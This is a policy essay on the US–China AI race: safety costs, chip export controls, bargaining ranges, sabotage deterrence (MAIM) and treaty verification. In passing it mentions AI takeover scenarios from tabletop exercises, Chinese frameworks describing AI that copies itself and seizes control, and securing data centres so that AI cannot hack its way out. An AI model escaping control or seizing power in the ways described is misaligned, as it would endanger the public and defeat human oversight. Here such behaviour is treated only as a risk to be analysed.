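A lead of about half a year fits Plan C. For Plan B, Washington would first have to widen the lead, for example with tighter export controls. But Plan C depends on one company's lead over the next, which may well be American. Graylin notes that the most popular model among users of Cursor, a programming tool, changed nearly every month in 2025. If a careful company's nearest American competitor is one month behind, the company can pause for only one month without losing its lead, even if China is seven months behind.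 To use the whole national lead, all the leading American companies would have to slow down together, and Washington has no reliable way to make them do so.

The value of a month's lead also depends on when a country uses it. Under Plan B, the government would save its lead until AI systems could do much of the alignment research. If such systems made researchers five times as productive, a four-month pause would yield as much research as 20 months do now. But the researchers would rely on systems whose alignment was in doubt, and a rival would have had longer to steal the technology.

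### What safety work costs

Many opponents of regulation worry that safety work would make America lose its lead. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander tries to calculate how much of the lead it would take away. He starts by estimating that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, which he considers equivalent to a lead of one to two years.

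He then estimates what it costs to comply with laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, starting with the tests. METR and Apollo Research do similar tests on budgets that he puts at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a large company, which is at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion that he expected GPT-6 to cost to train. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staffing and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1%. He thinks a later round of rules, such as outside audits and tracking of chips, might add another 1%. America's best model could then use about 9.8 times as much computing power as China's best, instead of 10 times.

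If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, and every doubling is worth the same amount of time, then a 2% increase in cost sets the United States back by only three to six days. Alexander's estimate could be far too low without changing his conclusion. The rules would have to double the cost of training, an increase about 50 times his estimate, to set the country back by roughly four to seven months, which is most or all of a six-month lead.

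Alexander's arithmetic is stronger than his assumption about the size of the American lead. If computing power alone determined the lead, American models would be one to two years ahead, but by most measurements they are well under a year ahead. Copying probably explains part of the difference, and better algorithms may explain more. In *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, an interview with Lindsay, Graylin argues that changing one line of code can increase computing power more than tenfold. He also mentions a Chinese food delivery company that trained a large model on 50,000 Huawei chips and ended up a few months behind the American frontier. If Graylin is right, the American lead is smaller than Alexander thought, but the safety rules would not cause any more delay.

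Some safety work may even protect the lead. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that securing a data centre so that an AI system can't hack its way out also makes it harder for Chinese spies to break in. A small rule that prevents an accident could also spare the industry the much harsher rules that a frightened government might impose afterwards. Alexander thinks selling advanced chips to China would damage the American lead far more than any of the safety laws would.

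His estimate covers testing and disclosure. Stopping work is more disruptive, and OpenAI reported significant costs and delays from its pause after the July break-in. But there is little sign that the United States lost its lead because of this pause. The gap on LiveBench did fall from about 9% in May to 3% in early October, according to The Business Times, but it had already fallen from 15% earlier in the year, before the break-in. Anthropic also had the best American score on that test, so delays at OpenAI are unlikely to explain the change. The full effect may appear only later, when OpenAI would otherwise have released the models it delayed. And one company's pause is weak evidence of how a pause by the whole industry would affect the lead.

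### Whether there is a finish line

A lead is worth most if the first country to build AGI wins for good. Graylin doubts that it would, because he expects AGI to keep changing and competitors to copy it. He notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. A lead in the laboratory may also bring little military advantage. Graylin says that the American armed forces can take more than 12 months to certify a model for national security work. China could close a six-month gap in that time. He also cites reports that the armed forces planned recent operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old.

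This weakens the case for racing more than the case for a pause. If being a few months ahead brings little lasting power, the United States gives up little by spending those months on safety. The nuclear comparison is also less discouraging than it sounds, since four years would be more than enough for Plan B.

Graylin's argument depends on progress staying gradual. If AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly, a country a few months ahead might pull away before its rival could copy anything. Graylin answers that even a very intelligent system would need time to run experiments and gain access to the outside world. That is convincing for medicine or weapons, but less so for software, where an AI system can quickly test its own changes.

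He also rejects the claim that China won't slow down if America does. He told Lindsay that China regulates AI more than the United States or Europe, and that its internet regulator has checked more than 700 models before release. But those checks are weak evidence that China would match an American pause, because they cover propaganda as well as safety, and a rule about what a chatbot may say does not stop a lab from training a more powerful one.

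Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, has a different objection. He argues that it would be crazy to launch AGI without numerical limits on its risk, which regulators expect before anyone may operate an aircraft or a nuclear reactor. No company can offer such limits today, and if researchers still cannot after a four-month pause, the United States will face the same decision with a smaller lead. Tegmark considers the contest a suicide race, in which it makes no difference who builds an uncontrollable system first.

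His standard may be stricter than necessary, because developers can combine several imperfect safeguards. OpenAI's improvements to its monitoring after the July break-in suggest that even a few weeks of work can improve safety somewhat, if the company's account is right. Nobody knows how much the same effort would help against a far more capable system.

It is also doubtful that a government would ever use its lead to slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Judging by their policies, the answer was "the larger, the better". Chinese models kept testing behind, yet Americans kept saying that China was catching up. Amodei wants to slow down, but he wants to keep the lead as large as possible first. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing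 down.

Washington could decide in advance how much of an American lead to use for safety. For example, once the United States was nine months ahead, American companies would spend three of those months on specified safety work. Washington would first have to decide whose measurement of the lead to use, since estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro alone ranged from two to eight months.

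## Does pressure on China make a deal more or less likely?

A lead over China can also help the United States in negotiations, because Beijing has more reason to compromise if it expects to lose the race. A country needs a deal less when it has a good alternative if talks fail, which negotiators call its best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA. Chip controls and a faster American AI programme worsen China's alternative, which may make Beijing more willing to negotiate, but they also improve America's, so Washington may no longer want to.

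Marsh does not claim to know which effect is larger. He thinks pressure may help if Washington wants a deal much more than Beijing does and Beijing is stalling. If both governments already believe they would do better with a deal, making the race safer for the United States could make it too hard to find terms both would accept.

### The bargaining range

Suppose an AI agreement would be worth 100 to the United States and China together. They can change how the 100 is divided by changing the terms, such as how strictly the agreement limits each country or how many American chips China may buy. Without a deal, the United States expects 50 and China expects 30. The United States will therefore accept any agreement that gives it at least 50, and China will accept any that gives the United States at most 70, since that leaves China at least 30. Both countries will accept a deal that gives the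 United States between 50 and 70, a range of 20.

Washington then tightens its chip controls. The table shows three effects this might have.

| Effect of the controls | US alternative | Chinese alternative | US shares that both would accept | Room for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50 | 30 | 50 to 70 | 20 |
| They hurt China badly and help the US a little | 55 | 15 | 55 to 85 | 30 |
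| The US gains exactly what China loses | 60 | 20 | 60 to 80 | 20 |
| They barely hurt China but convince Washington it will win | 80 | 25 | None | None |

The room for a deal is the value of an agreement, 100, minus what each side expects to get without one. Export controls therefore widen that room only if they lower China's expected outcome without a deal by more than they raise America's. If Washington becomes very confident in its prospects without a deal and China finds other chips, the two sides together would need 105 to accept a deal, which is more than any agreement is worth.

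Marsh suggests that, to the extent that the race is zero-sum, anything that improves America's alternative to a deal must worsen China's and so make China keener on a deal. That is true, but America's interest in a deal falls by the same amount. The range of terms both sides would accept stays 20 wide and shifts in America's favor, so the United States can get better terms, but a deal is no more likely.

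Pressure could even make a deal less likely if the terms are hard to adjust. Suppose the only practical agreement is an equal cap on both countries, worth 58 to the United States and 42 to China. Both would have accepted it before the controls. If the controls lead the United States to expect 60 without a deal, it will refuse the cap unless China adds something, such as guaranteed supplies of minerals.

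A government acts on what it believes its alternative to a deal is worth, and that belief may be wrong. Suppose Washington valued its alternative at 80 without counting the danger from AI itself. A new president thinks there is a 30% chance that the race will end in a loss of control that leaves the United States with nothing. He values the alternative at 0.7 × 80, or 56, which reopens a bargaining range 19 wide even though the controls have not changed. A president who takes misalignment seriously can therefore put more pressure on China without losing interest in a deal.

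Preparation at home has the opposite effect. If safety research halved that risk to 15%, the United States would have 68 instead of 56 without a deal, and the room for a deal would shrink to 7. The two tasks conflict here, but this is a poor reason to neglect safety, since the research would leave the United States better off if the talks failed.

### From the H20 to the November rule

BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs U.S. chip controls, says the rules of October 2022 and October 2023 restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make ones "critical for military advantage". The United States did not begin these controls to get an AI agreement.

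Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, created the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with the 2023 rules. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow them again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to an agreement over Chinese rare-earth magnets, so Washington has traded away a chip control at least once, though not for anything related to AI safety. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a considerably more powerful chip.

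China bought few of Nvidia's licensed H200 chips. Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had stopped shipping them to China, where the government was restricting imports, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026).

Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them in data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if the data centre gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or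 H200 chips. The rule counts data centres together if they share work, and it can apply to chips already installed.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk that they will end up in China. It exempts companies with American headquarters if they report their shipments monthly.

The rule leaves Washington some room to bargain. BIS will decide on licences case by case, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The administration could therefore ease the pressure without repealing the rule, by granting licences, but no American official seems to have offered this publicly.

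It is also unclear whether the administration meant the rule as leverage. The timing suggests it might have, since the rule took effect the day Trump met Xi. The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips* notes that Trump has threatened or imposed technology restrictions before other high-level meetings. But the rule also followed a Republican defeat in the midterm elections and a scandal over suspected chip smuggling, which both strengthened officials who wanted tighter limits.

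### How Beijing responded

The next day, China's Commerce Ministry said the United States had departed from the consensus between the two leaders and that China would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion.

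A week later China had still not retaliated. On 24 November it extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, three days before the suspension would have run out. Soon afterwards a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing aircraft.

Supporters of pressure could say that China accepted tighter controls and kept talking, but Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* offers other explanations. Xi faces a leadership congress in 2027 and wants calm abroad. He may also have hoped that Trump would overrule the officials behind the rule. Trump had just helped to reinstate Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of chip controls, although there is no evidence that this influenced Beijing. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said China was being patient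 while the United States decided what it wanted, and added, "We do have many options."

China can also apply pressure of its own. It extended the suspension of its minerals ban only until 27 January. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, and that its export controls helped force Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war. China imposed the minerals ban in December 2024 in retaliation for chip controls under Biden. It responded patiently to similar American measures in 2026, which suggests that its reaction depends heavily on what else it has at stake with Washington at the time.

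China's restraint also had little to do with AI. It protected a trade truce, and the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chips, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. In Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination on AI safety on the day the rule took effect, so the rule evidently did not end China's interest in the subject. But China has made no public concession on AI attributable to the controls.

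### Could Washington trade the controls away?

Supporters of chip export controls argue that Washington could relax them in return for Chinese promises about AI. This trade would work only if China wanted the chips and believed that getting them depended on its own conduct.

China's restrictions on H200 imports suggest that it puts little value on older chips, but it probably values the newer Blackwell chips more. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Blackwells, which the United States bars from export to China. If he is right, Chinese companies want these chips enough to find a way around the law, and Washington can offer them something they could not easily get at home.

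Trump, however, has talked about Blackwells as if China's conduct made no difference. During his visit to Shenzhen he told Fox News that in two or three years he would say "go ahead" to Blackwell sales, because Nvidia would have something better by then. If China expects to get the chips in a few years anyway, it has no reason to accept limits on AI in exchange for them. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so the decision might not be his. He also attached no conditions when he said in early December that China should not have access to two coming Nvidia chips that would surpass Blackwell, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says Two Forthcoming Nvidia Chips Will Surpass Blackwell* (2026).

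Congress could make a trade harder. The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* reports that the AI Overwatch Act, which would block Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months, has reached the final negotiations over the annual defence bill. A ban in law is a more credible threat than a presidential remark because China cannot talk Trump out of it. But if only Congress can lift the ban, the president cannot offer to lift it as part of a deal. The act would help a negotiator most if it let the president waive the ban in return for specified Chinese steps.

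### How much the controls slow China

Controls may be worth having even if the United States never trades them away in a deal, because they slow a rival down and give the United States more time for safety work.

Estimates of how much computing power China gets from abroad suggest that the November rule could matter a lot. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that has argued for strict controls, expects Chinese companies to rent about a quarter of their AI computing power abroad by the end of 2026 and nearly a third by the end of 2027. It expects smuggled chips to supply another 7% by then.

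If Washington closed both routes and China could not replace the chips, Chinese companies would have about 60% of the computing power they would otherwise have had at the end of 2027. Scott Alexander's rule of thumb is that a tenfold difference in computing power is worth one to two years. By that rule, China would fall about another three to five months behind, a large addition to an American lead of roughly half a year.

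The true effect would probably be smaller. A Chinese company could rent from several unconnected data centres that each stay below the threshold, or buy more chips at home. American officials also have to identify the real customer, and BIS has struggled to stop smuggling under simpler rules. But even half the effect would be useful, and few other measures would slow China without slowing American companies.

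### What China builds instead

A deal that limits AI would require each country to know roughly how much computing power the other has. Export controls may make that harder. Marsh argues that they encourage China to smuggle chips and to build its own supply chain. Owners of smuggled chips already have reason to hide them, and Americans have less information about chips that Chinese factories make for Chinese customers. A domestic industry would also make later controls less effective, which would reduce American leverage.

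The November rule may have another drawback. When a Chinese company trains a model in Malaysia, American officials can ask questions there and American suppliers know what they delivered. If the rule pushes that work into China, the company may have less computing power, but American officials will see less of what it does.

There is good evidence that China can make progress with its own chips, such as the food delivery company's model that Graylin describes. He thinks AI technology is too diffuse and fast-moving to contain. The evidence that export controls drive China to build its own chips is weaker. Beijing restricted imports of H200s that Washington was willing to sell, so it appears to want independence whatever the United States does. Lifting the controls would not stop China from building a domestic industry, but it might slow that industry by letting Chinese companies buy better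 chips from abroad.

Controls on chipmaking machines avoid part of this problem because they slow China's chip industry itself. Marsh finds them somewhat more promising than controls on chips, though he fears that in the long run they may speed up China's own production of such machines. Congress is considering such controls in the MATCH Act. Marsh would combine them with easier sales to China of chips that can report their location. China would get more computing power, and the United States would know more about where it was. That trade looks better for a future agreement than a complete ban or unrestricted sales, provided that China accepted chips that report their location to a rival.

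Pressure may also worsen relations. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that America's aggressive approach risks conflict and disrupts progress towards a global framework for AI safety. Events in the autumn of 2026 give this only limited support, since talks on AI continued during the dispute over chips. But those talks have so far required little of either government. The rivalry has not prevented an incident channel, but it could still prevent an agreement that required each country to open its data centres.

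### Whether China wants a deal for the right reasons

Even if pressure brings China to the table, China's aim may be to slow the United States down. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that is sceptical of arms control, argues that China knows it is behind on the most advanced models and the hardware to run them, and so would gain most by slowing everyone else while it sped up. More pressure would then make China more willing to sign a deal but not to comply with it. In the bargaining example, the deal would be worth less than 100 in total, because the United States would have to allow for cheating.

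This is a serious objection to promises that nobody can check. It is weaker against an agreement with good verification, because China would then have to choose between slowing down and getting caught. The institute also assumes that China sees little danger in AI itself. A Chinese government that feared losing control of its own systems would have a reason to want mutual limits even if it were behind.

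An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the two countries probably cannot reach a binding agreement for now. It recommends that each country reduce AI risks on its own, for the sake of its own national security, while the two governments discuss what they learn. Bargaining leverage matters much less under this approach because neither country is asking the other for a concession. But the approach would not stop a government that preferred to race.

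### Who had the leverage in two exercises

The AI Futures Project runs tabletop exercises in which players take the roles of governments, AI companies and AI systems. One participant has described two of these exercises online.

In the first, the American government was more competent and more worried about AI than the organisers expect the real one to be, and it proposed a long pause. Without a deal, the United States would probably have won the race, with some risk of an AI takeover, so China was willing to accept almost any agreement that gave it a share of the benefits. China could not persuade even Brazil, an economic partner, to support a counterproposal. The pause held, and the humans won easily.

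In the second, China was the competent and worried government, and the other players behaved roughly as they expected their real counterparts to. China considered both American dominance and an AI catastrophe unacceptable. It could put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power. But it had nothing to offer a United States that was ahead and did not want to stop, and the AI systems won easily.

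The United States had plenty of leverage in both exercises, but it wanted to use it to get a deal only in the first. If this pattern held generally, more pressure on China would add little, because the United States could already get an agreement when it wanted one, and more pressure would only make it more confident when it didn't.

Two games cannot establish this, however. The account comes from one player, and another run with the same roles might have ended differently. The organisers expect AI to become dangerous soon, and the second game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to strengthen its position. One person involved thought China could have played more aggressively. The games also gave the United States a large advantage in computing power. China's leverage over minerals helped make Washington back down in 2025, and it may be greater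 in reality than it was in the game.

### Sabotage as a substitute for a treaty

Threats of sabotage might also restrain the race without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) modelled mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

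Their argument starts with a state that tries to become the only owner of superintelligence. Every other state is in danger if it loses control of the system, and it can dominate them if it keeps control. Its rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project before it is finished. They could corrupt a training run in secret, launch a cyberattack on the data centre or, in the extreme case, bomb it. A government that expected this would not try to gain a monopoly.

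Hendrycks and his co-authors say that the AI superpowers are already in this position, but that keeping it stable would require care. They recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let one another see some of what happens inside those centres.

A credible threat of sabotage lowers what each country can expect from racing. If it cut the American alternative in the last row of the table from 80 to 50 and left China's at 25, there would again be room for a deal, with a bargaining range of 25. MAIM could therefore help produce a treaty as well as replace one. It would also need some of the same information as a treaty, because a state can't know when to carry out its threat unless it can tell what its rival is building.

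In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat would work. They argue that a country would lack the non-nuclear means to hit hundreds of targets, that its intelligence about the other country's AI would seldom be good enough to justify starting a war, and that progress towards superintelligence has no obvious line that would trigger an attack. Mazarr restates these objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

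The threat of attack would not necessarily discourage a race either. A country might be able to prevent the attack by reaching superintelligence before its rival struck, so it would have a reason to hurry and to hide its progress. Each government would watch the other nervously and might mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance, and the three warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

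Mazarr also disputes the comparison with nuclear weapons. The Cold War was stable because each superpower could retaliate after a first strike, which made striking first pointless. MAIM depends on a constant threat to strike first, so he thinks it reverses that logic.

An attacker might need to sabotage only the one project that seemed close to success, and might manage that in secret. But secret sabotage is a poor deterrent, because a country that does not know why its training run failed may blame its own engineers and start again. If it discovers the sabotage, it will probably hide its next project better. The threat of sabotage would be most useful against a single huge, conspicuous project, and least useful against progress spread over many companies and data centres, which is closer to how both countries develop AI now.

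In one of the AI Futures exercises, conventional missiles destroyed data centres and removed much of the world's computing power. Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, then became even more important because each month of its production was larger relative to the computing power that remained. This suggests that a war over data centres might spread to Taiwan. The players assumed that the missile attack would succeed, however, so the exercise is not evidence that a real one would.

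### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes that the United States make itself hard to defeat instead of threatening to strike first. He calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and Washington would restrain its use of new AI abilities against other countries. It would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and on signs of misuse or loss of control, and keep investing so as not to fall far behind.

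Most important to Mazarr, it would prepare the country to withstand attacks and accidents. This would include stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure, plans for running essential services when some of their systems fail, and work on alignment and control. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes deterring conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient, so that a rival would gain less by attacking it.

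Resilience makes the United States better off without a deal, but unlike export controls or plans for sabotage, it does little to make China worse off without one. Beijing therefore has less reason to respond by arming. Resilience may slightly reduce Washington's interest in a treaty, for the same reason that better alignment research might. But it also makes the United States safer from both China and a rogue AI system, and that protection remains if negotiations fail.

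The proposal depends heavily on Mazarr's belief that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, without a moment when one country could subdue the rest. He acknowledges that leaders might panic if they believed otherwise. A promise not to attack would then be hard to trust, and better hospitals and power grids would not protect a country from a rival that could disarm it. Mazarr's case is strongest for the next few years, when serious accidents and cyberattacks seem more likely than a sudden shift in power.

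Parts of it could also make an agreement harder to check. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing AI facilities so that nobody can destroy them all, but hidden facilities are difficult for inspectors to count. Marsh worries that very secure data centres would greatly reduce the theft of models but also leave outsiders knowing less about AI progress. Washington could reduce this conflict between protection and inspection by declaring where its data centres are and protecting them with backups and strong defences instead of secrecy.

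### What winning would require

A former researcher on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team argues that the United States could not avoid all this just by getting to AGI first, as many people who want to race assume it could. He thinks it would also have to contain China, by which he means stopping China from ever reaching certain abilities. In his example, a Chinese system that could disrupt the command of American nuclear weapons would be dangerous even if it worked only a small percentage of the time, and having a more reliable American version would not remove the danger.

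The United States would then need confidence that China had really given up. Otherwise China might catch up in secret, or lose control of its own AI while rushing to do so. Researchers have done little work on methods for confirming that another country is not building AGI. The United States would need these methods as much if it won the race as if it negotiated, so they are worth preparing now.

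By the same argument, the United States may also overestimate the value of its alternative to a deal. A president who counts only the benefits of arriving first leaves out the burden of policing China afterwards, perhaps for decades. If that burden lowered the value of the American alternative in the table's last row from 80 to 65, a deal would be possible again, with a bargaining range of 10.

If superintelligence is decisive, the country that gets it first might be able to impose inspections and detect cheating. But China would have strong reasons to resist before the United States reached that point, including by attacking. If the American lead turned out not to be decisive, Washington would still have to negotiate.

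## Would China keep a deal, and could the United States check?

An agreement on AI would protect the United States only if China kept it. China's statements give some idea of what it wants, and its record on a promise it made in 2015 suggests how it behaves when keeping its word becomes inconvenient. Neither is enough to rely on, so much depends on how well American officials could check whether China was complying.

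### What Beijing has asked for

Xi was repeating an established Chinese position when he called in Shenzhen for AI to stay under human control. Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, had used almost the same words at the UN Security Council in September 2025, according to CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons*. So Xi was not simply reacting to the American chip rule of three days earlier. But Ma was arguing against weapons that operate without human intervention, and Xi's wording is broad enough to cover civilian systems too.

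Beijing's most detailed proposal is the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which it published at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan calls for risk assessment, safety testing, shared information about threats and a mechanism for emergencies. Much of it covers other subjects, such as data centres, clean electricity, open-source software, help for developing countries, and AI in factories, hospitals and farming. It proposes no inspections and no limit on how capable AI may become.

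Premier Li Qiang told the same conference that a shortage of AI processors and restrictions on scientific exchange made AI's risks harder to manage. He also warned that AI could become the "exclusive game" of a few countries and companies, the Greek news site Liberal.gr reports. At the APEC summit that autumn, Xi promoted a World AI Cooperation Organisation that could set rules for AI. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* notes that Chinese officials have suggested basing it in Shanghai.

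In September 2026, China's foreign ministry reacted angrily to an essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a global AI slowdown. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) explains that Amodei also wanted to keep restricting China's access to chips so that the United States would stay ahead. The slowdown China rejected would have kept it in second place, so its reaction doesn't prove that it will never slow down, though many Americans could take it that way. How China would respond to an offer of equal limits is still unknown.

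### Fear, industry or chips

The best evidence that China fears losing control of AI comes from its technical bodies. The national committee for cybersecurity standards published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025 and made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. The 2024 version had already described AI that copies itself, gathers resources and tries to seize control from people. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "red lines" for developers. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024.

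None of these documents forces a company to stop training a model. Chinese companies also keep releasing the weights of very capable models, and nobody can withdraw weights once they are public. A government whose main concern was loss of control would probably have restricted these releases, unless it thought today's models were too weak to pose that risk.

The Chinese government's plans and spending fit better with the view that it cares mainly about using AI in industry. Transformer reported that Beijing's main AI plan does not mention AGI and that the state has not pooled the country's computing power. If this reading is right, China would give up fairly little by accepting a cap on the largest training runs, and it would probably keep to the cap as long as its companies could keep using their existing models. That could change if factories and hospitals came to depend on larger models.

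The third possibility is that Beijing uses talks about safety to loosen the chip controls. Li came close to saying so when he named the shortage of processors, and Ma told the Security Council to "firmly oppose unilateralism and protectionism". But governments usually want something in return for a concession, and asking for it openly is not a sign of bad faith. The timing matters, though, because if Washington lifted all its controls on the day China signed, China would have one less reason to comply afterward. Karl Mueller, writing in the Perry World House collection, notes that rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. Washington could, for example, license chips a few months at a time.

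These motives can coexist, and Chinese officials probably weigh them differently. On present evidence, industry is the main motive, and the fear of losing control is real but untested. A Chinese offer to admit inspectors could test that fear, because China would be less likely to make one if the fear were weak.

### The promise of 2015

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage. Washington had applied pressure beforehand by charging five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in 2014 and openly considering sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit.

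The hacking did fall. The American security company FireEye, in *Redline Drawn* (2016), tracked 72 groups it suspected of working from China and found far fewer successful intrusions. However, the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye thought Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure had all contributed, so the promise can explain only part of the decline.

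The improvement did not last either. By 2018, with the trade war under way, American officials were saying that China had broken its promise. That December the Justice Department charged two men, alleging they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security for years to steal from technology companies. Beijing denied it.

China seems to have restrained itself while it wanted good relations and expected cheating to have serious consequences, and to have stopped doing so when both conditions weakened. Its compliance therefore depends partly on what the United States does after signing, so a president should not estimate it once and treat it as fixed.

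The agreement was also badly designed. It contained no method of checking compliance, so the United States had to rely on its own spies and on private companies. It also distinguished commercial espionage from national security espionage, which is hard to do when a jet engine design has both commercial and military uses. There is now a similar argument about distillation. In September 2026 three American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models, KPBS reports, and China's Commerce Ministry replied that many AI companies use the technique.

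One broken promise about hacking is limited evidence of whether China would keep a deal on AI. A hacker needs a laptop and can deny everything, whereas a large training run needs thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and several weeks or months. Breaking an AI deal would therefore be slower and easier to notice.

### Why checking can replace trust

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the United States gains G from a deal that China keeps and loses L if China breaks it undetected. If the chance that China complies is p, the deal is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive when

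p > L/(G + L)

If G is 10 and L is 30, the United States should sign only if it thinks China is more than 75% likely to comply. Few Americans are that confident. If monitoring reveals most breaches early enough for the United States to respond, and this cuts L to 5, the threshold falls to 5/15, or 33%. A president who thinks China is 50% likely to comply with either deal would expect an average loss of 10 without monitoring and an average gain of 2.5 with it.

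Monitoring may also raise p, because a government that expects to be caught has less to gain by cheating. But if inspections exposed American secrets worth 4, the threshold in the example would rise from 33% to 60%. China has to make the same calculation about the United States, whose policy can change with every election, so American laboratories would have to admit inspectors too.

A country that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to break a rule on large-scale AI. A country could lie about what it ran on its chips, describe the work honestly and hope nobody noticed it was forbidden, run undeclared work in a data centre that inspectors know about, or hide a whole data centre. If inspectors would catch 95% of the first three kinds of breach but only 40% of hidden data centres, a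 sensible cheat would hide a data centre, and the system as a whole would be about 40% reliable.

No single method covers all four, as the table shows. "Inference" means running a finished model, as opposed to training one.

| Method | What it detects or prevents | What it misses | Readiness | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other intelligence | Large sites; leaks about secret projects | Small or disguised sites; most of what a known site computes | In use now | Nothing that the other country has agreed to reveal |
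| Chip registry | Chips missing from the declared stock | Chips that escaped the count; what the chips do | A national one could start soon; no shared one exists | Owners and locations |
| Inspection of large data centres | Missing chips, tampering, some false declarations | Sites that nobody declared | Nuclear inspections offer a model; AI versions need trials | Equipment and layout; possibly models and code |
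| Devices on or beside chips | Undeclared work and false descriptions | Chips without the devices; skilful disguises | Basic versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them | Ideally only a pass or fail; a flawed device could leak far more |
| Inference-only refitting | Training on known chips | Hidden chips; training elsewhere on a model's output | No working package yet | Which models a site runs |

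### Satellites, spies and employees

Satellites can find large AI data centres without anybody's permission, because the sites run hot and need conspicuous cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Below that, data centres become hard to tell apart from other buildings.

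Ten thousand chips are not many now, but they are enough to train a capable model. DeepSeek says it trained V3, its model of late 2024, on 2,048 chips, which would need about a fifth as much power as ten thousand. Satellites would therefore miss a project of a size that was impressive until recently. V3 is far from today's frontier, though, so the example doesn't mean that China could secretly build the most advanced AI in a warehouse.

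Epoch AI used public sources to locate data centres that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and it looked only for large ones. Intelligence agencies with better satellites should find more.

Intelligence agencies can also recruit informants, intercept messages and break into networks. Baker and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But evidence from spies is hard to share, because a government that uses it to prove a rival's violation may expose its source.

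Inspectors could also learn about breaches from the many people who work on AI. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such employees regular private meetings with inspectors, rewards for reporting a breach, and a narrow list of questions so that they do not reveal trade secrets. This could start sooner than any other measure that needs China's cooperation, because it requires no new technology. But a Chinese engineer would take a great risk by reporting his government, and a government that planned to cheat would choose a small, loyal team. That team could shrink further as AI takes over more of the research.

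### Counting the chips

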